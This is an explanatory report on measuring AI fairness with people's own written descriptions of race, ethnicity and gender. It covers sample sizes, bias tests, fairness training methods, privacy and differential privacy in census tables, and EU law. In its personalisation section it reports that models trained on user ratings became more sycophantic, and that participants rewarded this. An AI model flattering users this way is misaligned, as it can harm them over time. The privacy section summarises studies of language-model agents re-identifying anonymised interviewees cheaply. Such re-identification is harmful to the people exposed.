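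The pupils' text would have given an auditor little data for measuring that gap, because only 38% of pupils mentioned a race or ethnicity. The auditor could have compared only 27 of the 70 pupils whom the school had recorded as African-American with 7 of the 29 White pupils. Pupils who mention their race unprompted may also differ from those who don't.

A pupil who leaves race out of an answer here may still have a racial identity and be willing to state it. The question never mentioned race, and a pupil in a classroom might well think first of being a student. When Croll and Gerteis asked directly about race in an open field, most people wrote a standard label. An auditor who needs to know people's race therefore has to ask about it, even when using an open field. Belitz and colleagues could see who was missing only because the school had its own fixed-list records.

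The answers pupils did give mostly matched those records. Of the 65 pupils who mentioned gender, 64 gave answers that matched, and the other was non-binary. Answers about race were often more specific than the school's label, naming a particular country or, for White pupils, origins such as Portuguese or Irish.

### How many people a group needs

Specific answers produce small groups. PRISM's 1,500 participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways, which is fewer than six people per description before coding. For a group of *n* people with an error rate of *e*, the usual 95% margin of error is

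margin = 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) ÷ n)

At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for 25 people and 1.2 points for 2,500. Making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many people. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups, where it can give a lower limit below zero. For two errors among 25 people, an exact calculation gives a range of about 1% to 26% for the true rate.

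*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to show a disparity in a group of a given size. For example, if a system normally fails for 10% of people, it would fail for three or more members of a group of six by chance only about 1.6% of the time. Two failures, a rate of 33%, would not be enough to show a disparity.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Splitting the patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members.

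Merging small groups gives a more stable estimate, but only for the combined group. An auditor could reasonably merge Hmong and Vietnamese people if the system made similar errors for both, but there would be too little data to check whether it did.

Pooling gives each group its own estimate but also uses data from related groups. Herlihy and colleagues model a group's error rate as a sum of contributions from race, age, gender and some medical facts, plus an adjustment for that exact combination. A penalty on the size of these terms keeps them near zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns each group's raw rate, and with a very heavy one, it gives every group the same average. The researchers choose the strength of the penalty by testing how well the model predicts data they held back.

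For groups of 25 people or fewer, the pooled estimates were much closer to the true values than the raw rates were. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But if a system fails one small group for a reason that related groups don't share, pooling pulls that group's estimate towards theirs and understates the problem. Pooling also requires deciding which groups are related, and an open field doesn't determine that.

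Oversampling avoids these compromises by collecting more data from small groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of people needed to compare two groups:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (σ₁ + σ₂) ÷ gap)²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a simple error rate *e*, σ is √(e(1 − e)). If the two groups' true error rates are 4% and 10%, the audit needs about 536 people. The best split is about 212 from the first group and 324 from the second, because the group with more variable results needs more people.

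Finding 324 members of a rare group is the hard part. Pao and Pai's figures imply that it would take a random survey of about 77,000 people to find that many who write a transgender, non-binary or other gender term. Recruiting them directly, as Wang, Saperstein and Pierson did, costs far less but relies on an existing fixed list. An auditor who oversamples must also weight the groups back to their real shares before reporting an overall error rate.

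If none of this is possible, the auditor can at least report the uncertainty. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary sampling variation can reverse a fairness audit's conclusion. It argues that auditors need rules for deciding when to fix a gap, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

### Testing language models with people's own terms

Tests of how a language model handles descriptions of people do not face this shortage, since a tester can write as many sentences as needed, but the tester must still choose whose words to use. Meta built HolisticBias, a set of test sentences, partly to broaden the vocabulary of such tests. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) explains that earlier tests used broad terms such as "Asian", so they could not detect a bias against Japanese people in particular.

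In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) assembled 594 descriptive terms across 13 areas, including disability, religion, body type and social class. They started with their own suggestions, used software to find related words, and then asked more than two dozen people, including experts and members of the groups concerned, to comment and add terms. They combined each term with nouns like "grandmother" and 26 sentence templates to produce about 460,000 sentences, such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother."

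The wide range of identity descriptions exposed failures that a test of race and gender alone would miss. When a speaker mentioned being an autistic dad or a hard-of-hearing woman, BlenderBot 2.0, a Meta chatbot, replied that it was sorry to hear that. It also failed to recognize the term "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color). A separate program for detecting offensive messages was likely to flag sentences such as "I'm gay" or one that mentioned the speaker's limb difference.

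To measure this, Smith and colleagues used a classifier that sorts replies into 217 conversational styles, then calculated how much the mix of styles varied from one term to another. The larger version of BlenderBot 2.0 varied more overall than the smaller one. Sympathy was the biggest source of variation in both, but the larger version varied less in sympathy and more in envy, curiosity and confusion. The measure counts any difference as bias, although some differences are harmless, such as showing more sympathy to someone who has just lost a job.

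These models are from 2022 and far behind current ones, but the test sentences are still in use. Zhang and colleagues describe HolisticBias as a foundational resource for fairness testing. It is still a list, though, and its creators acknowledge gaps. The terms are in American English, few are names of nationalities, and the sentences do not combine two descriptions, as in "queer person of color". A sentence about a Deaf grandmother also can't show whether a chatbot gives good answers to Deaf grandmothers, who may ask different questions and never mention being Deaf.

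Smith and colleagues also used the sentences for training. They labelled each reply by how far its style leaned towards the model's typical style for that descriptive term, then trained the model to lean less. The variation in style across terms fell by 24% for the larger version of BlenderBot 2.0 and by 13% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. BlenderBot expressed sympathy and confusion much more evenly across terms, but it also expressed more hate and envy, repeated the test sentence more often and became slightly more offensive. Smith and colleagues do not recommend widespread use of the technique without more research.

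Meta AI trained a program to rewrite text to mention a different group, for example changing "Women like to shop" to "Nonbinary people like to shop". It then trained a language model on the altered text. Users pick the new group from preset options, such as "nonbinary/underspecified", so this method still depends on a fixed list.

### Why training methods want a short list

Many methods for making a model fairer start by dividing the training examples into groups. One of the best known is Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains a model to minimise the error of whichever group it currently serves worst:

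minimise, over models, the largest value of (average loss in group g), over all groups g

Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. To calculate each group's average loss, the developer must know which group every example belongs to, and each group must have enough examples for its average to be meaningful. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that, in a test on celebrity photographs, Group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 92.9% on average. That kind of dataset has a few groups with many photographs in each.

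If a developer used uncoded answers about identity to define groups, many groups would contain only one person. The worst-served group would then be the person with the highest loss. A flexible model can memorise the correct output for that person without improving for similar people. Coding the answers into categories first would reduce the problem, but some groups would still be small.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes fairness overfitting, in which a model gives up accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise. The risk is greatest beyond what the paper calls the resolution limit, where the uncertainty of an estimate is larger than the gap. The paper proposes counting only the excess, the part of a gap that sampling variation can't explain. If the estimated gap is 8 points, the excess is 2 points when the confidence interval runs from 2 to 14 and zero when it runs from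 −4 to 20.

This stops a developer from correcting for gaps that are only noise, but a group too small to produce a significant gap then has almost no influence on training, however badly the model treats its members. The people an open field helps most are often in groups this small. To serve them better, a developer would have to collect more data or pool groups, as an auditor would.

### Training without group labels

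A developer can avoid naming groups by focusing on the people a model serves worst. In a dataset of 1,000 people, no group of 100 or more can have a higher average loss than the 100 people with the highest losses. If training lowers the average of the 100 highest losses, it also lowers the highest possible average loss for every group of that size or larger, including groups that nobody thought to record.

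*Fairness without demographics in repeated loss minimization*, which the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cites, applied this idea to systems that developers retrain on data from their remaining users. A group that gets poor service may leave such a system, so the next version has even less data about it. Adversarially reweighted learning, a 2020 method by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues that Tomar cites, adds a second model that searches for recognisable kinds of examples on which the main model does badly and gives them more weight in training.

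These methods need no identity data for training, so they would protect people who left the field blank or wrote something coders couldn't categorize. The protection weakens as groups shrink. To cover a group that makes up 0.4% of 1,000 people, training would have to focus on the four people with the highest losses, and their recorded outcomes may be wrong. Adversarial reweighting is also limited because the second model can find a badly served group only if its members look alike in the data.

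*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a model that learns to divide people into groups and uses a separate classifier for each. It proves a limit on how much worse the result can be than if the developer had used the real groups. The limit depends on how closely the learned groups match the real ones, which a developer without identity data can't measure. Ghosh and colleagues had the same problem when they compared classifiers.

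### Many overlapping groups

Group DRO usually puts each person in one group. Multicalibration allows people to belong to many groups at once, which suits self-descriptions better. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur. For example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of returning to hospital do return. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a model can be calibrated for a group and still treat some of its members unfairly.

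Suppose a community has 50 people who would each repay a loan with 90% probability and 50 who would each repay with 30% probability. A model that scores all 100 at 60% is calibrated for the community, since 60% are expected to repay. But a lender that requires a score of 80% would turn away the 50 reliable borrowers. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated for every group in a large collection. If one of those groups consists of the 50 reliable borrowers, the model fails this requirement because it scores them at 60% when 90% are expected to repay.

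The training procedure starts with an existing model and goes through the groups one at a time. Within each group, it compares the average score of people with similar scores to their average outcome. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it shifts those scores to match, then rechecks the other groups, because correcting one group can create errors in another that shares members with it. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth overall, so the process eventually ends. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the final model is no less accurate than the starting one.

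Someone who writes that she is a Hmong American woman could count as Hmong, Southeast Asian, Asian and a woman, and as any combination of these. The yes-or-no themes that Wang, Saperstein and Pierson extracted from self-descriptions already allow such overlapping groups, since each theme defines a group of people whose text mentions it.

The guarantee covers only groups above a chosen minimum size that the model can identify from the data it has. In the first, looser version of the proof, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of one over the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 1,000 groups to 2,000 would take about 10% more data, while halving the smallest group's share would take 64 times as much. An auditor can therefore add many themes with little extra data, as long as none of them is rare.

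Multicalibration also doesn't equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare two cities, one where a forecaster correctly gives each day an 80% chance of rain and one where the chance is 20%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but on every sunny day in the wetter city, the forecast had said rain was likely. Similarly, a multicalibrated model can wrongly reject reliable borrowers more often in a group with a higher default rate.

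*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers in industry often struggle to define the groups and that definitions change as laws and policies do. Its method, in use at Meta, needs only a list of features to protect, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's score to find combinations where the score is wrong, and repeats this until results on held-out data stop improving.

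Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models, and it reduced prediction error on 88.7% of more than 120 models. These figures show that MCGrad improves predictions at a large scale, but they don't measure gaps between racial or gender groups.

The closest test to one on self-descriptions is in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026). It uses 447,998 online comments, with 13 overlapping groups based on whether a comment mentions a gender, religion, race or LGBTQ identity, so a comment about Muslims falls in the same group whether or not a Muslim wrote it.

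### Giving the model a person's own text

A developer could skip groups and give the model a description of the person it is serving. Lenders couldn't do this with racial identity, since US law forbids them to discriminate by race in credit decisions, but chatbots routinely adapt to what users tell them. Most recent research on this approach uses descriptions of people's values and preferences, with demographic information as a baseline.

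Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used people's ratings on questions such as whether a comment was toxic. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them, for example "High tolerance for offensive language". Another model then predicted the person's remaining ratings from the profile. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings.

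Demographic details generally helped the model little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where knowing someone's party or ideology helped a great deal. In a dataset of toxicity ratings, sorting people into two groups by profile predicted their answers better than sorting them by country. When people were sorted into more profile groups, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them.

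These profiles are free text, but a model wrote them, so they are closer to assigned labels than to self-descriptions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people edit or write their own. They leave open whom the profiles represent badly, and say researchers may still need demographic data to measure disparities between groups.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) partly answers this question. Its profiles come from a 57-question survey that scores people on 19 values, such as security, achievement and tolerance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for advice on dilemmas, and a second model rated which values each answer expressed. The match between those ratings and the user's own ranking of values is scored from −1 to 1.

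| What the model had about the user | Match with user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 |
| The values most relevant to the question | 0.37 |
| The same, plus training for those values | 0.52 |

Demographic categories gave no benefit here. The best method's average match ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a user ranked highest, and was lowest for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default training favours caution and concern for others. Human readers found only a small effect for the version without extra training, rating the targeted values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale.

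*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a better test because people judged models that had been adapted to them. In the study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama, and the second was the same model trained on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. The third had the same kind of training, plus a small set of numbers learned from each individual's ratings. The fourth was given a text description of the user, containing either demographic facts alone or those facts and a summary of the user's written preferences and past conversations.

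| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a text description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on a varied population's ratings brought most of the gain, and tailoring to the individual added about 1.5 points. Text descriptions made the model perform worse than the ordinary one, largely because its replies became shorter and participants tended to prefer longer ones. A larger or better-instructed model might use descriptions well, but these results suggest that more information about a person doesn't always lead to better answers.

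The trained models were also more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits could harm users in the long run.

When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This kind of text therefore seems to stay accurate longer than many answers about ancestry. Participants were also much more comfortable with personalisation based on what they had chosen to say or rate than with personalisation based on guesses from their demographics, chat history or psychology.

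Personalisation can improve service for everyone and still widen the gap between groups. If it raises average satisfaction from 60 to 70 for one group and from 50 to 55 for another, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. The main results of PRISM-X are averages over all participants, and the original PRISM sample leaned towards White, Western and English-speaking people, so the averages could hide a difference like this. A description can also trigger the behaviour that HolisticBias detects, such as a chatbot offering condolences to a user who says they are autistic.

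### What nobody has tried

No published work seems to have used people's open answers about their race, ethnicity or gender to train a model to narrow the gaps between groups. Separate work has covered parts of this. Meta's bias tuning used terms that communities helped choose, but put them into template sentences. Multicalibration can handle thousands of overlapping groups, but researchers have tested it on ordinary columns of data and on identities mentioned in comments. Personalisation uses individuals' own words, but to please each user rather than to narrow gaps between groups.

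Suitable data are scarce because self-description datasets are small and some larger collections with self-reported labels restrict training. Meta's licence for Casual Conversations v2, for example, restricts training on certain labels. A proper experiment would train the same model with checkbox labels, with coded open answers and with no identity data, then compare the gaps between groups on people none of the versions had seen. *In your own words* collected self-descriptions from 1,004 people, which would be too few because a theme that appears in 5% of the answers covers only about 50 people.

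## What are the privacy costs of an open answer?

Training a model on self-descriptions would mean storing thousands of short texts that could identify their writers. A written answer is more likely than a ticked box to reveal who gave it, and the risk is highest for people whose answers are unusual.

### The crowd around a record

Suppose a bank publishes the records behind its audit with the names removed. Each record gives a customer's gender, age band, city and race, and whether the customer has missed a loan payment. Forty women aged 30 to 39 in one city ticked "Asian". If a colleague of one of these women looks for her record, the colleague finds forty matches and can't tell which is hers.

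Now suppose the bank used an open field and published the answers. Of the same forty women, 22 wrote "Chinese", 17 wrote "Vietnamese" and one wrote "Hmong and Basque". The last woman's group has shrunk from forty to one, so a colleague who knows her background can see whether she missed a payment. The other women are in smaller groups too, though groups of 17 or 22 still give them some privacy.

K-anonymity is one way to measure this. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on all the fields an outsider might already know. For these forty women, k is 40 with the checkbox and 1 with the open field, because k is the size of the smallest group of matching records. Publishers can raise k by removing fields or merging values, such as by replacing exact ages with age bands.

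A high k doesn't always protect people. If all forty women had missed a payment, the colleague would learn that she had missed one without finding her record. The publisher also has to guess which fields outsiders can look up, and ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. In free text, any phrase might match something an outsider knows, so the publisher has no fixed set of fields to protect.

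### What people give away in a sentence

People also include facts that nobody asked for. Someone answering a question about race might write, "My father is from Samoa and my mother is Sicilian. I grew up above their bakery in Duluth, and since my cancer treatment I have gone to church there every week." This invented answer is 31 words long, the same as the median answer on race that Wang, Saperstein and Pierson collected. It contains no name, but a neighbour would recognise the writer from the town, family business, illness and religious habit.

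Language models now let strangers identify people much as a neighbour could, by connecting scattered details to public web pages. Most of the evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, held with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. The company published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports an early attempt that identified six of 24 scientists whose transcripts mentioned specific research projects. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their system had named nine correctly and two wrongly. They couldn't confirm these matches because the true identities are not public.

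They also tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real names. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, so the rate for forum users in general is likely lower than 67%. The low cost matters more for a dataset maker, because someone could afford to try every record.

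In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. To test models against known identities, they had a language model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model configurations named 47% to 48% of these people. Without searching the web, three models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

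These rates don't apply directly to self-descriptions, because everyone in the Reddit sample had a public web page and the interviews ran to about 800 words. However, the first answer, at about 130 words, contained nearly half of the personal facts in an interview. Nobody seems to have run such a test on short answers about race or gender. A one-word answer like "Vietnamese" is almost useless as a search query for finding a person, so most of the added risk comes from rare combinations and from questions that ask for whole sentences.

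### Publishing less

The simplest defence is to publish coded categories and keep the text private. In the example, "Hmong and Basque" might become "Asian; White", which hides the woman better if others in her city have the same codes. But outsiders then can't check the coding or regroup the answers, which they can do with PRISM's published text. FHIBE's "Not listed" label omits even the broad category.

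A dataset maker can also share the text only on request. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) recommends sharing interview material in tiers. Outside researchers would get access to the original transcripts only under a data-use agreement, or would run their code on them inside a secure system that the text never leaves. A researcher who wanted to try a different codebook could send it to the dataset's owner and get back new totals. This keeps recoding possible, but it takes staff and money for as long as the data exist, and the owner can refuse critics.

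Masking or rewriting the text lets more people read it, but masking names alone does little to prevent identification. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of traceable interviews, at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In a demographic field, false facts would also lead an auditor to assign people to the wrong groups.

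*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which a model identifies the main topic of an interview, keeps the detail on that topic and makes the rest more general. That suits an interview about work, where the speaker's home town is incidental. But in a self-description the identifying details are the topic, so a model that kept "Samoan and Sicilian" would leave the writer exposed to re-identification, and one that changed it to "Pacific and European" would produce roughly what a checkbox would have recorded.

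Software can at least remove the incidental details. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) reports that a model running on the researchers' own computers found over 91% of the sensitive information in interview transcripts, more than a human reviewer did, and that 94.8% of the text kept its original sentiment. Neither figure shows that the method is adequate for a fairness dataset, because one missed detail can be enough to identify someone, and a text can keep its sentiment after losing the facts that an auditor needs.

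### Totals, and why they leak

Publishing only totals avoids releasing any individual's text, but totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a clinic reports that it has 12 Samoan patients, three of them with diabetes. A month later, after one more Samoan woman registers, it reports 13 patients, four of them with diabetes. Neighbours who know she registered can work out that she has diabetes. The same kind of subtraction works on large sets of tables, and researchers have reconstructed individual records from published statistics.

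Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. It requires any published result to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Publishers usually meet this requirement by adding random numbers, called noise, to each total. If the clinic's noise typically moved a count by several people, a reader could not tell whether a change from 12 to 13 was real or due to the noise.

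The version that the US Census Bureau adopted (zero-concentrated differential privacy) has an exact definition. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one person. An algorithm M has a privacy-loss budget of ρ if, for every number α greater than 1,

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ αρ

D_α (Rényi divergence) measures how much the probabilities of the possible results differ between the two datasets, and it is zero when those probabilities are identical. A smaller ρ therefore means more privacy and more noise. Each new table uses some of the budget, so a publisher can't release unlimited detail and keep the same guarantee.

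### How SafeTab-P decides how much detail a group gets

The 2020 US census produced tables for hundreds of detailed groups, such as Basque, Nigerian and Navajo Nation. The Census Bureau could count many of these groups only because people had written in their origins. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm that protects privacy in these tables. The algorithm processes one combination of place and group at a time, such as everyone of Thai origin in one county.

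SafeTab-P first uses 10% of the available privacy budget to make a rough, noisy count of the group, which it compares with three thresholds. A group below the lowest threshold gets only a total. Larger groups also get a breakdown by sex and age, with 4, 9 or 23 age bands depending on which thresholds they pass. The algorithm then uses the other 90% of the budget to make new noisy counts at the chosen level of detail.

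The published privacy budget implies that the first count of a detailed group in a county has a 95% margin of error of about 33 people. Two groups of equal size in different counties can therefore get different amounts of detail by chance.

The margin of error for the final counts is approximately

1.96 × √(9 ÷ (2 × budget))

where the budget is the part spent on the second step for that kind of place. The Bureau chose about 1.92 for detailed groups in the nation and in each state, which gives a margin of three people, and 0.143 for counties, towns and neighbourhoods, which gives 11. Broad regional groups, such as "European", have a margin of 50, since an error of that size matters less for a large group. Halving a margin uses four times as much budget.

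The 9 in the formula comes from letting people name many origins. One person could have up to eight race codes and one ethnicity code, and so appear in nine groups in the same set of tables. The noise must be large enough to hide such a person in all nine groups at once, even though few people have that many codes. Haney and colleagues calculate that a limit of three race codes would have cut the margins by a third at the same level of privacy. The Bureau kept the limit at eight because a lower one would have discarded some people's origins.

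Noise can also create groups that don't exist. If nobody of Thai origin lives in a county, a random number could still produce a published count of six. SafeTab-P therefore withholds small totals below the state level. For detailed groups in a county, the cut-off is 21, which removes 99.99% of the false counts but also removes many real groups. The noise level and cut-off imply these chances for a group that receives only a total:

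| People in the group in one county | Chance of a published count |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 15 | 16% |
| 21 | 54% |
| 30 | 95% |

When a group of ten does get a published count, the figure is at least 21, more than double the true number. Haney and colleagues note that this upward bias is strongest for the smallest groups. The tables also need not be consistent, so a group's state totals may not add up to its national total.

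The Bureau also decided in advance to publish only national and state totals for detailed groups that had fewer than 50 people nationally in the 2010 census. Because this decision relied on 2010 data, it revealed nothing about anyone's 2020 answers. However, the 2010 census kept only two codes from each written answer, so a group that people tended to name third could have looked smaller than it was.

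SafeTab-P still makes small groups much easier to see nationally than a short list of categories would. For a group of 60 people nationwide, the published total is usually within three people of the true count. The loss is mainly in local data, and it affects the groups that write-in answers were supposed to make visible, such as a few dozen families in one county who want to show that they need an interpreter.

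A fairness audit would lose more, because it needs error rates as well as head counts. Suppose a system fails for four of 20 people in a small group, and the auditor adds county-level noise to both numbers before publishing them. The published result could plausibly be no failures among 25 people, or 11 among 14. The same noise would barely change a rate based on 400 failures among 2,000 people. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the exact error rates private and acting on the gaps between groups, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor's account.

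### Risks that anonymity doesn't remove

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that these techniques address only part of the danger of collecting demographic data. Differential privacy can stop a reader from learning one person's ethnicity, but it gives people no say over who holds their data or how the holder uses it.

Someone who obtains a record of a person's race or sexuality can use it to discriminate against them, and governments can use such data to find people to detain or deport. People who fear this may change how they behave or stop using a service. An organisation can also reuse data for purposes that nobody agreed to. For example, in 2019 the US government built PATTERN, a tool that used demographic data and criminal histories to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and suggest programmes for them. The next year, the Bureau of Prisons was ordered to use it to help decide which prisoners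 to send home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Other risks apply to whole communities, including members who never shared their data. US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, so data about some people helped the authorities watch others. Companies that hold the data also decide which gaps between groups count as unfair. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of insurers, who made it normal to charge people more because of the statistical risk of their demographic group.

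An open field reduces the risk that people must accept a category that doesn't fit them. But it makes misuse more harmful, because a paragraph about someone's family and faith contains more to exploit than a ticked box. Asking people directly still has one advantage over guessing, which is that people who fill in a form know the data exist. Those whom a company labels from their names or photographs may never find out.

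Andrus and Villeneuve suggest giving communities control of the data. In a data cooperative, people pool their data and govern it together, while in a data trust an independent trustee manages it for them. Some Indigenous tribes have run their own data collection and rejected outside rules that define membership by "blood quantum", the share of a person's ancestry that counts as Indigenous. Under these arrangements, members of the group could also write the codebook that defines what an open answer means. But companies have little reason to use these arrangements unless required to, and payment for data could draw in mostly poorer people.

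### Why companies often don't ask

Many companies collect no data on race in any format. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on policies about demographic data. Nearly all said lack of access to such data was a major obstacle. Most companies that collected their own data had users' age and gender, but few practitioners outside employment, health care and some financial services had data on race. One who worked on social media said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

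Privacy law was part of the reason. Legal teams often refused requests to collect demographic data on the principle that a company should collect no more data than it needs, and fairness work was too experimental to prove a need. Discrimination law also discouraged collection, because companies feared that if they measured a gap and had no plan to fix it, someone could use the measurement against them in court.

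Low trust was the other main barrier. When one social media company asked users whether they would share more demographic details to make search results more diverse, most said no, and some worried about what the company would then hide from them. A few practitioners were not confident that their own employers would use the data only for fairness work. Some suggested that outside auditors could require companies to make enforceable public promises about how they use it.

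One platform discussed in the interviews let users enter their own term under "custom gender", and a practitioner there warned colleagues that these users were not necessarily non-binary. A health-care practitioner worried that with very detailed answers a patient might "become an N of 1", a group of one with nobody to compare against. The woman with the rare combination of origins has the same problem, since her answer makes her both easy to find and hard to include in a comparison.

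Andrus and colleagues recruited people partly through their own contacts, and 80% of them worked in the United States, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also took place before the European Union changed its rules on using sensitive data to look for bias.

### What EU law now allows

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the current rule on bias detection, these include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not included, which partly explains why companies hold data on them more often than on race.

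The restriction can apply to more answers when the field is open. A company that asks users to tick a gender collects no special category data from the answer alone. If it gives them a blank box, some may mention their sexual orientation, faith or medical treatment. The company then holds special category data it never meant to ask for.

An organisation may use such data only under an exception in Article 9, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act provided a substantial public interest basis. It let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, use special category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring.

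The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The new article also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and systems and models that are not high-risk. In those added cases, the possible bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits this use of data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, and the extension creates no duty to look for bias.

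Six conditions apply in every case, and several of them fit written answers badly:

| Condition in Article 4a | Likely effect on an open field |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough | The organisation may struggle to justify full text if coded categories would do |
| Limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymisation | Replacing names with codes won't hide a writer whose text is identifying |
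| Strict, documented control of who has access | Human coders need authorisation and a duty of confidentiality |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | The organisation can't publish the answers or let outsiders recode them |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Nobody can regroup the answers years later under a new list |
| A written record of why the data were necessary | The organisation must explain why it needed sensitive data at all |

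The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the article doesn't mention free text. But the ban on access by others clearly rules out using this provision for a public dataset like PRISM. A dataset maker who wants to publish sensitive self-descriptions would need a different legal basis, most obviously the explicit consent of the people who wrote them. Removing names would not exempt the text from the GDPR, which still applies to data that someone could trace to a person.

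Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in a joint opinion of January 2026 to keep the exception narrow, with a strict necessity test, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the result as an extended legal basis that still applies only when the processing is strictly necessary.

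A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that a new Article 9(2)(k) would allow some processing of special category data that ends up in AI training sets. This could matter for written answers that contain more than the question asked for. The proposal was not part of the July regulation, and the European Parliament was still working on the personal-data part of the package in April 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

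## When is a fixed list the better choice?

American employment rules set the demographic categories, so an auditor who has to comply with them must use a fixed list. EU law, by contrast, mainly limits how an organisation may use sensitive answers.

### Rules that name the groups

For sixty years the main example of a fixed list was the EEO-1, which large employers filed each year with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It divided workers by ten job categories, two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which made 140 cells, and counted each worker in exactly one. Hispanic or Latino workers of any race formed one group. Everyone else was White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or "two or more races". A woman who was both Black and Hispanic was therefore counted only as Hispanic.

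The grid was crude, but every employer filled in the same one. Hsu reports that the figures were seldom enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators checked. Suppose instead that employers had collected free text and coded it themselves. Two banks each have 1,000 managers, of whom 40 are Mexican American and 60 are Brazilian American. One bank codes Brazilians as Hispanic and reports 10% Hispanic managers. The other follows the federal definition, which leaves Brazilians out, and reports 4%. An investigator would see a large difference between the banks even though their managers have the same makeup.

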